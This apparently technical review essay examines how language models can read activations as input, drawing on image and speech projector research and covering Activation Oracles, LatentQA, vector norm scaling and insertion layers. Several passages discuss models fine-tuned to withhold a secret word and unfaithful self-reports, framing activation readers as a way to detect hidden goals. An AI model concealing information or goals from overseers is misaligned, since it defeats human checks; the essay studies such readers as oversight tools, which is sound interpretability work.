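# Activations as an input modality: what image and speech projectors teach about training language models to explain their own internal states

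## How a language model can take images, sounds and activations as input

An activation reader is a language model trained to take a language model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These internal states, or activations, are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. People cannot read them directly, and a model's account of its own reasoning may not match what it computed. A reader that could put activations into English would let someone check whether a model has information or a goal that its output does not show.

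The method comes from work on images and speech. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups showed that a language model trained only on text can learn to use vectors from an image or sound encoder much as it uses words. Since 2024, researchers have tried the same method with activations.

### Vectors inside a language model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, in a table learned during training. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers.

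Words enter the model only through that table. Every later step is arithmetic that works on any vector of the right width, whatever its source, which is why the model can also take images as input.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (26 of them in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google). Each layer has two parts. Attention lets every position gather information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, an early paper on reading activations, write one layer as

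$$\hat h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \hat h^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell})$$

Here $h^0$ is the token embedding, MSA is attention, MLP is the feed-forward network, and $h^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one position after one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

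These equations omit normalization, which matters to anyone inserting a vector by hand. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most current models use pre-layer normalization, in which each part of a layer first rescales its input to a roughly standard length and computes its update from the rescaled copy. The first equation then becomes $h + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$. As a result, attention and the feed-forward network respond to a vector's direction and hardly at all to its length. But the residual stream keeps its original length, and the updates are added to it unscaled, so later layers barely change a very long vector and soon overwhelm a very short one. The stream also tends to grow from layer to layer, so an activation from the middle of a model is usually much longer than a token embedding, and anyone who inserts it elsewhere has to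 choose its length.

### The image pipeline and the speech pipeline

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a very simple image system. Its encoder, a network that already turns pictures into vectors, is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides the picture into a grid of patches and outputs 256 vectors, one for each patch. The language model, Gemma-2-2b, cannot use these vectors directly, because they have the wrong width and their directions don't correspond to the ones it uses. Each vector therefore passes through a projector, a module that maps outside vectors into a form the language model can take. Here the projector is a single matrix. It produces 256 soft tokens, which are vectors with the width of a token embedding that need not match any word in the vocabulary.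 The soft tokens go into the input sequence between the marker that opens the text and the user's words. Gemma-2-2b then processes the whole sequence as usual and writes an answer.

Only the projector learns. During training the system receives a picture, a question and a correct answer, and it adjusts the projector to raise the probability that the language model gives to that answer:

$$\log p(a \mid S, q) = \sum_i \log p(a_i \mid S, q, a_{<i})$$

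where $S$ stands for the soft tokens, $q$ for the question and $a_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer. The error signal travels back through the unchanged language model to the projector. Nobody specifies what a soft token for "dog" should look like. The projector finds whatever vectors get this particular model to produce the right words.

The design took shape over about two years. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, introduced Frozen, which trains an image encoder to produce two vectors of token-embedding size for a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed weights. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, also kept the encoder fixed and trained only a linear map between the two models, a method called LiMBeR. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, connected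 the models with a larger module, the Q-Former, in which 32 learned query vectors gather information from the image by attention. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, returned to a single matrix for their model LLaVA, but in a second stage they also trained the language model, using 158,000 examples that GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions without seeing the images. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats BLIP-2's arrangement of two fixed models and a small trained bridge as a reusable template.

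Speech works the same way, except that the encoder's output has to be shortened first. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a transcription system, SLAM-ASR, whose encoder produces 50 vectors per second of sound, so half a minute of speech would fill 1,500 positions. They join every five neighbouring vectors end to end, which leaves ten per second, and pass the joined vectors through a projector that they call linear, though it has two layers with a nonlinear step between them. The soft tokens go into the user's turn, followed by a written instruction, and the correct transcript serves as the answer in training. Again, only the projector is trained, and four hours on four GPUs were enough. Ma and colleagues found that chat models did better than models without chat training, and they suggest that a chat model may treat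 the sound vectors as a foreign language and translate them.

A few months earlier, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) had built *SALMONN*, which handles music and everyday noises as well as speech. It has two encoders and a Q-Former that compresses 30 seconds of audio into 88 soft tokens. It also uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. Both lines of work continue, with the broader audio framework *SLAM-LLM* (2026) and *SALMONN-2* (2026).

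### The activation pipeline

This recipe doesn't require the input to be images or sound. Merullo and colleagues recognized this in 2022 when they named their method LiMBeR, for Linearly Mapping Between Representation spaces. They left images out of the name because one could map any representation space to any other, including text to text.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) applies this to activations from models that play Taboo, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The target model is the one whose activations someone wants to explain. The researcher runs it on a prompt that does not contain the secret word and saves the activation vector at one position after one layer, called the source layer. A good position is the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model is about to give its hint.

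The researcher then writes a new prompt for the reader, containing the number of the source layer, a placeholder token (in practice a question mark) and a question, such as "What is the secret word?" After the reader's second layer, the injection layer, the program scales the saved vector to the length of the residual stream vector at the placeholder and adds it to that vector. In later layers, the reader's attention can draw on the placeholder as it does on any word. If this works, the reader answers "tree".

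Training follows the formula for images, with activations replacing soft tokens. Karvonen and colleagues assembled about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, and questions about the words just before or after the saved position. All these activations came from the original model, before it was trained to keep a secret. The reader therefore receives activations from a Taboo player only after its own training is over, so a correct answer about them has to come from a more general skill.

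This pipeline has no projector. The reader begins as a copy of the target model, so the vector already has the right width, and LoRA matrices inside the reader do any remaining adaptation. AE Studio, an AI research company, uses a method closer to the image systems. It keeps the language model fixed and trains a tiny adapter that, in its simplest form, multiplies the activation by one number and adds one learned vector.

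### From patching to training

The first groups to try this, in early 2024, did no training. Chen and colleagues relied on a chat model's ability to repeat or summarize a message. They asked LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to summarize a message, but put placeholders where the message should have been and overwrote these with an activation at layer 3. The activation might come from a much deeper layer, so the method can only work if different layers use a similar format. Chen and colleagues supposed that they do, since all layers add to the same residual stream. To test the method, they took descriptions of small game worlds and asked which of two states an object was in. The model chose correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, about as well as a classifier trained on 100 labelled examples.

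They also saw that the model tended to keep writing after it had described the activation. An activation for Mount Everest might yield the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", in which the second half is general knowledge and doesn't come from the activation. To address this, they scored each word by how far its probability drops when the activation is absent.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized the idea in *Patchscopes*. The user chooses a prompt, a position in it, a layer, a model to read the activation, and a function that transforms the activation before it is inserted or leaves it unchanged. Many older methods are special cases. They count LiMBeR's image captioning as one, with an image model as the source and a learned linear map as the function. In one experiment, they had a model read activations taken from the last word of "Alexander the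 Great" at successive layers. It described the early activations as Great Britain, later ones as the Great Depression, and still later ones as Alexander. They also cautioned that the reading model's own layers can contribute information, which is true of every method of this type. A correct answer therefore shows that the fact can be decoded with the help of those layers, but does not show that the activation held all of it.

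Untrained reading also has a weakness, because a model's early layers have only ever processed vectors fresh from the embedding table, and an activation from a middle layer is unlike any of them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, responded by training the reader to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they also call LatentQA. They compare their method directly to visual instruction tuning, with questions and answers about activations instead of images. They gave a target model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saved activations from the conversation that followed. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction, and they fine-tuned the reader on these together with the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents this fine-tuning as the cure for the mismatch in Patchscopes, but lists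 generalization to new cases as a difficulty.

Karvonen and colleagues worked on that difficulty. Earlier readers were each trained for a narrow task, such as describing what a model believed about its user. An Activation Oracle (AO) is trained on the varied mixture described above, and it accepts one vector or many, from different layers, as well as the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues state their goal as language models that "accept LLM activations as an input modality". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and employs several of the authors, gives a similar description in its own account of the work, treating activations as an input that can be given to a model, like text.

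### Reading, steering, probing and asking

Reading an activation is very similar to steering with one. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its residual stream to change its behaviour. For example, a vector associated with trees makes the model talk about trees. An AO takes in vectors by the same addition, but it is trained to describe them in reply to questions. In the Taboo game, reading and steering can be hard to tell apart, because a reader that was merely steered towards trees would also say "tree". Asking whether a statement is true is less open to this problem, since steering the reader towards the statement's topic does not determine whether the answer is yes or no. Researchers can also use a reader to steer a model. Pan and colleagues ask their reader a question, choose the answer they want, and adjust the target model until its activations make the reader likely to give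 that answer.

Probing is an older method and takes less compute. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled activations to detect one property. To find the Taboo word with probes, someone would have to list the candidate words in advance and collect examples for each. Anthropic hopes that AOs can act as probes "on demand", with a written question in place of a labelled dataset. The drawback of AOs is that the reader is a whole language model, so it may infer from hints in the activation something that the target model never computed. A linear probe has little capacity for such inference.

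Asking the Taboo players for the word directly is useless because they were trained to withhold it. An AO is a copy of the model from before that training, so it has not learned to withhold the word. Ordinary self-reports are also doubtful. Chen and colleagues point to evidence that the reasoning a model writes before an answer does not always reflect how it reached the answer, and that models answer differently when they also have to explain themselves.

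### The argument from images to activations

The hopes for activation readers rest on an analogy, which one can set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models can learn to read vectors from outside encoders.
2. Activations are such vectors, and they carry content.
3. Researchers can get correct descriptions of activations to train on.
4. So researchers can train a model to explain internal states reliably.

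The first premise is secure. Merullo and colleagues got usable soft tokens even from BEIT, an image encoder trained without any language, although the captions often described an object's general properties but got its exact name wrong. The second premise also has good support. Probes find content in activations, the Alexander experiment tracks that content as it builds up, and activations should, if anything, be less foreign to a copy of the target model than images are.

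The third premise is much weaker, because nobody can look at an activation and say whether a description of it is right, as anyone can with a captioned photograph of a dog. In the Taboo game, the experimenters know the word because they planted it, and the answers to the training questions follow from a text or an instruction that somebody can read. But we would most like explanations of states that nobody planted and no text reveals, and nobody can write training answers for those. The conclusion also claims reliability, which the premises do not obviously support. Karvonen and colleagues report that their AOs often guess wrong and tend to answer even when their confidence is low, because nothing in their training taught them to express uncertainty.

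## How large the inserted vector should be

Inserting a vector into a language model requires choosing its length as well as its direction. The direction carries the content, but changing only the length can make a model that hasn't been trained to read such vectors give an empty description instead of a correct one. Image researchers and activation researchers have arrived at seemingly opposite rules for choosing the length.

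### How long visual tokens are

In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured the norms of visual tokens, the soft tokens that stand for image patches, in several open models. Text embeddings in these models have a norm of about 1. Visual tokens leave the projector with an average norm of 40 in LLaVA-1.5 and 57 in Qwen-2.5-VL. In KimiVL and GLM-4.1V, their norm is just under 5, which is still several times the text norm.

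The length of the inserted image vectors comes from the image encoder. Most encoders are deep pre-norm networks, so their residual streams grow from layer to layer, and their training doesn't tie the final length to that of another model's embeddings. Encoder outputs had an average length of 29 for CLIP and about 72 for the more recent SigLIP and MoonViT. A projector could shrink them to any size, but the training loss only measures how likely the right words are.

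### Why a long vector turns slowly

Because a pre-norm layer rescales its input, the size of its update hardly depends on how long the vector is. Call that size $C$, and let $\phi$ be the angle between the update and the vector $h$. The update has two parts. The part along $h$, of length $C\cos\phi$, only stretches or shortens it. The part at right angles to $h$, of length $C\sin\phi$, turns it. After the layer the vector reaches $\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi$ in its old direction and $C\sin\phi$ sideways, so it has turned by an angle $\theta$ given by

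$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

If $C = 2$ and $\phi = 90$ degrees, values chosen only for illustration, the formula becomes $\tan\theta = 2/\lVert h\rVert$. A text token of norm 1.08, the average in LLaVA-1.5, turns about 62 degrees in one layer, while a visual token of norm 40 turns about 3 degrees. The table applies the same assumptions to the norms that Li and colleagues measured.

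| Model | Visual token norm | Text embedding norm | Visual token turns | Text token turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 3° | 62° |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 2° | 67° |
| KimiVL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 23° | 67° |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 24° | 68° |

Later layers use a vector's direction, so a vector that cannot turn keeps roughly its original meaning. Li and colleagues call this "representational inertia". The difference from text tokens is greatest in the first few layers, because the norms of text tokens grow too. Under the same assumptions, a text token has a norm of 6.4 after ten layers and turns only 17 degrees in the eleventh.

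A test for the effect in four real models compared each token's direction before and after every layer. As the formula predicts, visual tokens changed direction less than text tokens in all four models, and the gap was wider in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL than in the models with shorter visual token vectors.

A fifth model, Ovis 2.5, is an exception. It has a vocabulary of visual words whose vectors have an average norm of 64, against 1.38 for text, yet its visual and text tokens turn at nearly the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that a discrete vocabulary removes the inertia. But the formula has no term for where a vector came from, so one of its inputs must be wrong for this model. The updates at image positions may be larger, or the vectors that enter the model may have norms below 64. Ovis averages several visual words for each patch, and averaging vectors that point in different directions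 generally produces a shorter vector.

The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions. Every token in a layer gets an update of the same size, at the same angle, and the perpendicular part of the update points in a random direction. The last assumption is a problem for Li and colleagues' argument that attention between a word and the part of the image it refers to weakens when visual and text vectors turn by different angles. They show that the expected cosine similarity of a visual and a text vector shrinks in each layer by the factor $\cos\theta_{\mathrm{vis}}\cos\theta_{\mathrm{txt}}$, and that this factor is largest when the angles are equal, if the product of the two tangents stays fixed.

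Shortening the visual tokens changes that product, however, because it increases $\theta_{\mathrm{vis}}$ and leaves $\theta_{\mathrm{txt}}$ unchanged. In the LLaVA-1.5 example, the factor would fall from 0.47 to 0.23, so by this argument shorter visual tokens should make the problem worse. Random rotation can only reduce similarity, so if shorter tokens help, it must be because a trained model rotates its vectors in a useful direction. The rotation formula still holds, but the proof about attention doesn't support shortening the visual tokens.

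### What happens when visual tokens are shortened

Li and colleagues' remedy is to put a LayerNorm after the projector. LayerNorm standardizes the $D$ entries of a vector, which gives it a norm of $\sqrt{D}$, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. They initialize the gain to $T/\sqrt{D}$, where $T$ is the average norm of the text embeddings, so that every visual token has norm $T$ at the start of training.

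For $D = 4{,}096$ and $T = 1$, the gain is about 0.016. It also scales down the error signal on its way back to the projector, so the projector hardly learns. To correct this, the method divides the returning signal by the average gain and leaves the forward computation unchanged.

They tested this in the LLaVA-1.5 design with two language models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0 with the LayerNorm alone, and to 61.3 with both the LayerNorm and gradient compensation. With Qwen2.5-7B, the LayerNorm alone lowered the score on MMBench, a broad test of questions about images, from 76.8 to 75.6, and adding compensation raised it to 77.7. On MM-Star, a similar test, the score fell from 50.3 to 48.1 with the LayerNorm alone and rose to 50.6 with compensation. Each result comes from a single random seed. The Llama result is still fairly persuasive, but the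 Qwen gains of under a point are not.

The largest improvement was on MMLU, a text-only exam in many school and university subjects, where Llama's score rose from 45.2 to 53.2. Because the exam has no images, the norm of the visual tokens can have affected this score only through training. The second training stage updates the language model's own weights, and visual tokens with large norms may push those weights further from what text needs. Finished models show traces of such adaptation. In Qwen2-VL, the embeddings of the two markers that open and close an image have norms of about 2.4, while no other token's norm is much above 1.

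A LayerNorm alone does not bring visual tokens down to text scale. When Li and colleagues left the gain at its default of 1, it had moved only to 0.96 by the end of the first training stage, so the visual tokens still had norms above 50. This matters for designs like *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026), a small model for reading security screenshots. Its projector ends in a LayerNorm meant to keep visual tokens from dominating or vanishing in the first attention layer. At that model's width of 2,048, a gain of 1 would give visual tokens a norm of about 45. Whether they match the text in scale depends on the actual gain and the norms of the text embeddings.

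When the gain started at text scale, training roughly doubled it, from about 0.02 to 0.04. The turning rates of visual and text tokens diverged slightly and then stabilized, and Li and colleagues conclude that perfectly equal rates may not be best. Their evidence supports keeping visual token vectors within a few times the length of word vectors, but it does not show that an exact match is best.

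### Speech projectors can aim at a word

In speech, researchers can often avoid choosing a size for the inserted vector. A stretch of speech has a correct transcript, and each token of the transcript already has an embedding, so they can train the projector to reproduce those embeddings. *SpeechMapper* (2026) describes a projector trained this way using the embedding table, without running the rest of the language model. It works on new tasks even before a short second stage of training refines it.

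An updated version, in *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026), trains on several losses, including cosine similarity to the target embedding, which depends only on direction. Another is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries, which is zero only if the length is also right.

The scale of the embeddings also affects such a loss. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026) uses squared error divided by the mean squared magnitude of the target embeddings, to keep training stable across language models. Li and colleagues measured average embedding norms of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.38 in Qwen3-8B, so without the division the same relative error would count about three times as much in Qwen3-8B.

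These systems show that soft tokens work well for speech when their norms match those of text embeddings. They don't establish the right norm for activations, because a model's activation halfway through an argument doesn't correspond to any one word whose embedding norm we could copy.

### Untrained readers have a narrow range

Users of Chen and colleagues' untrained method soon found that they had to scale the activation before inserting it, and that the results depended heavily on the scaling factor.

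A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits activations into a sparse sum of learned directions, called features. These directions have no natural length, so the experimenter has to choose one. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the vector at "X" with a feature's direction, and tried 32 scales between 0 and 200. The model gave contradictory explanations at low scales and definitions that would fit any word at high scales.

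At intermediate scales, often 30 to 50, the model predicted the first word of its answer with relatively high certainty, and the best explanation frequently came from this range. But the range varied by feature. Certainty alone was also a poor guide, because it was often highest at very low scales, sometimes at zero, where there was no inserted vector to explain.

They measured the cosine similarity between the original feature and the vector at the last position of the prompt, deep in the model. This similarity kept rising after the explanations had become generic, so the model was making less use of the feature even though more of it was reaching the place where the answer begins.

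Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, also treat the best scale as varying from vector to vector. They insert at the embedding layer and, for each kind of data, choose six neighbouring scales from a grid between 0.1 and 23.3. They generate one description per scale and keep the best. With a small trained adapter, the choice of scale mattered less, because more features got an accurate description at all six scales. Learning a single scale for all vectors helped little by itself.

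Trying six scales and keeping the best answer requires a way to score the answers. For SAE features, a model can write text that fits the description, and we can check whether the feature becomes active on that text. Pepper and colleagues score the winner again with fresh samples, because the highest of six noisy scores is too high on average. Nobody has a comparable test for an activation from a model that may be hiding something, so a person who picks the most sensible of six answers may be picking the one they expected.

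### The Activation Oracle rule

Karvonen and colleagues avoid choosing a number by taking the length from the place where the vector will go. If $h$ is the vector at the placeholder after the reader's second layer and $v$ is the activation, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The activation's own length cancels out, so a short vector from an early layer, a long one from a late layer and a difference between two models' activations all enter with equal strength. The sources need no separate calibration, but the reader cannot use any information that the length contained.

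Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If $h$ and $v$ are perpendicular, $h'$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $h$ and lies at 45 degrees to both, so the placeholder and the activation contribute equally to it.

Researchers who later retrained AOs on Qwen3-8B kept the formula but multiplied the added term by 2, which reduces the angle between $h'$ and the activation to about 27 degrees. Most scores improved only slightly, but the score on a test for invented details, where higher is better, rose from 79 to 85 percent. The researchers suspect that language models tend to spread their attention over many tokens, so a single token that carries the whole answer needs extra weight.

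Rules other than norm matching can also work. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Karvonen and colleagues overwrote the vector at layer 0 with the normalized activation times a constant, and that reader also learned to answer questions about activations.

### Vectors that grow during training

Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder vectors with activations in their open models, as Pan and colleagues had done in *LatentQA*. During training, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew before they reached the point of injection. They became 20 times longer with injection after the first layer, and 100,000 times longer in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with injection after the second. Adding the activation to the placeholder vector instead, with matched norms, solved the problem.

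A possible reason is that replacement discards the placeholder's own vector $h$, so the layers before the injection can lengthen $h$ without disturbing anything the later layers read. If the norm of $h$ also sets the length of the inserted activation, those layers can strengthen the activation by lengthening $h$. With addition, lengthening $h$ scales both terms equally, so the mixture keeps its direction and there is less to gain.

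*Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that the norms of image and other perceptual tokens also increase significantly from epoch to epoch when only the module that maps them into the language model is trained. The extreme norms did not appear in a second training setup in the same paper.

The norm that vectors reach in training is weak evidence about which norm works best, because training can lengthen vectors even when length makes no difference. If the loss depends only on a vector's direction, a small move along the vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles always makes the vector longer. Training a projector updates its weights rather than the vectors directly, but the vectors can still grow in the same way.

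### The natural language autoencoder rule

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead scale every inserted activation to a fixed norm $\alpha$. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The first model receives the scaled activation in place of a token embedding, before any layer has run. In their open models, $\alpha$ is much larger than the norm of a typical embedding.

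They chose $\alpha$ by trial. Before the two models train together, the first one learns to write summaries of the text from which each activation came. For each candidate scale they trained it twice, once with the correct summaries and once with the summaries shuffled, and compared the final losses:

$$\text{gap}(\alpha) = L_{\text{shuffled}}(\alpha) - L_{\text{correct}}(\alpha)$$

A model trained on shuffled summaries can learn how summaries are usually worded, but can't learn to predict them from the activation. The gap between its loss and that of a model trained on correctly matched summaries therefore estimates how much the second model gets out of the activation, and the scale with the largest gap was kept. This method takes little compute but is rough, since a large vector also disturbs the loss at the start of training. It also favours the scale that best conveys the content of the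 text, which may not be the best scale for conveying a hidden goal.

Their rule of thumb from these trials is to set $\alpha$ near the 75th percentile of many activation norms collected at the source layer, so that the activation enters the bottom of the reader with about the length it would have there. They add that the reader is sensitive to $\alpha$, that they did not retune it during the main training, and that a learned affine map did slightly better in informal trials.

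In experiments that retrained AOs on Qwen3-8B, every run that inserted activations in the NLA manner did clearly worse than the AO formula. The two methods differ in the layer, in the vector's length, and in whether the activation replaces the placeholder or is added to it, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of length.

### Whether the two rules conflict

Li and colleagues improved an image model by shortening the inserted vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, got the best results from activations when they made the vectors long. They hypothesize that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches the depth where the weights can read it, but they say they have not studied the mechanism carefully.

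The rotation formula accounts for both results. With ten layers and $C = 2$ again, if each update is at right angles to the original vector and to all the other updates, together they move the vector by $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3. This rotates a vector with initial norm 1 by 81 degrees, leaving hardly any of its original direction, but rotates one with initial norm 40 by only 9 degrees.

The language model may need those ten early layers to turn image features, which come from another network, into something it can relate to words. An activation from the middle of the same model has already been through that stage and is in a format that the middle layers use. The early layers normally process fresh embeddings, so they are more likely to damage the activation than to improve it. Inertia would therefore be a problem for image features but would protect activations.

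On this account, attention operates on a rescaled copy of the inserted vector, so a vector of norm 40 has the same effect on attention in the first layer as a vector of norm 1 with the same direction. The norm instead determines for how many layers the original content stays readable at the vector's position.

Not all the evidence fits this reconciliation. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) compared visual tokens with the vectors that a language model computes for the words of captions. On entering the model, the visual tokens already resembled vectors from its middle layers more than vectors from its early ones. If so, images should benefit from inertia too. The difference may lie in what gets trained. Krojer and colleagues kept the language models' weights fixed, so the projector had to produce vectors that didn't need the early layers' processing. Li and colleagues trained the language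 model too, so its early layers could learn to process the image. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their reader, which ought to have let its early layers adapt to short activations, and they still found that scale mattered. AOs are a further complication, because they work despite matching the activation's size to that of the stream near the bottom of the model. This may be because attention copies the content to other positions before later updates obscure it.

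To test the hypothesis, one could train several NLA readers with different values of $\alpha$ and, for each value, a second, protected reader in which the early layers cannot write to the placeholder's position. Other positions can still read from the placeholder, but its vector stays unchanged until the source layer, where the program sets it to that layer's usual length. If a large $\alpha$ helps because it protects the activation from changes in the early layers, the protected readers should do equally well at every $\alpha$, and about as well as the best unprotected reader. If the protected readers do no better than the unprotected ones at small $\alpha$, the hypothesis is wrong and length helps in some other way.

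The same block would test the other half of the account in an image model. If short visual tokens help because of what the early layers write to the image positions, then blocking those writes in a model with short tokens should lower its scores.

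## At which layer to insert the vector

An activation from layer 20 of a language model is in the form that layer 21 normally receives. If it is inserted into a copy of the model at the same depth, the copy can process it as usual, but only the layers above that point can relate it to the question. If it is inserted near the bottom, almost all the layers can do this, but it is in the wrong form for the lowest ones.

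Image features come from another network, so they are not native to any layer of the language model. Vision-language models usually insert them at the input layer, and studies of these models show what can go wrong when the early layers cannot use a vector in the form they receive.

### Facts that image models fail to recall

Language models seem to look up facts about an entity in their early layers. When a prompt contains "Perito Moreno Glacier", early feed-forward networks add facts about the glacier, such as its location in Argentina, to the vectors at the name's token positions. Later layers carry the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested whether this lookup still works when the model is given a picture of the glacier instead of its name.

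Fourteen image models answered questions about things shown in Wikipedia pictures. For comparison, each model's own language model answered the same questions but was given the thing's name instead of the picture. Each pair answered 1,000 questions, all about things the image model could name. Eleven of the 14 image models did worse than their language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven models, with and without a prompt to reason before answering.

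| Model | Name | Picture | Name, reasoning first | Picture, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Some of the eleven lost only 2 to 4 points, which is close to what chance could produce, while the LLaVA models lost 11 to 18.

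To find where the lookup happens, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the picture. They then estimated how much restoring the undisturbed output of each attention and feed-forward component would repair the answer. In the language models, the early layers at the positions of the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position mattered. In the LLaVA models, only the middle-to-late layers at the last position did. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers, whether they got a name or a picture.

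Venhoff and colleagues conclude that LLaVA models recognize the object in an image too late, after the layers that recall facts about it. To test this, they took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its language model got right. They copied the outputs that the language model's early feed-forward networks computed from the object's name into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35 percent of the answers, compared with 16 percent when they copied the same outputs to random positions. The early outputs are therefore some of what the LLaVA model lacks. But these outputs may contain the fact itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the model lacks them because it recognizes the object too late.

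In a more direct test of lateness, they copied the LLaVA model's own image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, which should let the lookup run on them again. This repaired only 13 percent, less than copying to random positions did. That result counts against the timing explanation, but the test may have failed because a late-layer vector is in the wrong form for an early layer.

The effect of reasoning before answering is better evidence. When a model writes down the name of the thing in a picture, the name becomes ordinary word embeddings, which enter at the first layer and pass through the recall layers. With this reasoning, Pixtral-12B answered as well from pictures as from names, and LLaVA-1.5-13B closed half of the gap between the two. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve, perhaps because its written reasoning was often poorly structured.

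The length of the visual tokens is probably not the main cause. Li and colleagues found that visual tokens are even longer in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-1.5, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only two points. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this small loss to the model's training on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data.

### What visual tokens resemble at each depth

Venhoff and colleagues also compared the projector outputs of three LLaVA models with word embeddings. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.06 to 0.08, so the two kinds of vector are almost at right angles. They take this as a sign that visual tokens don't fit the language model's input space. But an average over many words is a weak test, because a visual token for a dog only needs to be near "dog", not most of the vocabulary.

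Krojer and colleagues looked at nearest neighbours instead, and widened the search beyond the embedding table. They ran about 3 million captions through each language model and stored the vectors of the words at eight depths. For each visual token, they found the five most similar stored vectors, and GPT-5 judged whether their words fitted that part of the picture. Across 15 image models and all depths, 68 percent of visual tokens had a fitting neighbour, compared with 32 percent when the search covered only the embedding table.

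The visual tokens resembled text from the middle layers, but the exact layer varied between models. In a model that joins the image encoder SigLIP to OLMo-7B, most neighbours of the visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B in place of OLMo-7B, the closest neighbours came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens were taken from. Visual tokens in six widely used image models also resembled text from the middle layers.

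This seems to conflict with a result from Venhoff and colleagues, who trained linear probes to identify the object in a picture. In the LLaVA models, the probes worked well only from the middle-to-late layers on. But these probes read the vectors at the question's token positions, so they show the layer at which the object's identity reaches the question. The visual tokens may have carried it from the start.

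The two studies may describe the same problem. A visual token can look like a word's vector at layer 8 when it enters the model, but it has not passed through the earlier layers that add facts to the word's vector. Those layers may be unable to use the token in that form, in which case nothing adds the facts. Neither study tested this directly, and Krojer and colleagues caution that they did not check whether the words they found for a visual token affect the model's answers.

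### What similarity scores fail to show

*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) found that four standard scores of similarity between visual and text vectors did not reliably distinguish pictures from noise. The paper tested 13 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, replacing every visual token with random noise of the same length. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points. The finding casts doubt on the common practice of measuring similarity at each layer and interpreting a rising score as a sign that the language model is taking in the picture.

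One of these scores, $\sigma_1$, compares the space spanned by the 30 main directions in which the visual vectors vary with the corresponding space for the text vectors. It is the largest cosine between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Its median over the models was 0.71 for real pictures and 0.83 for noise.

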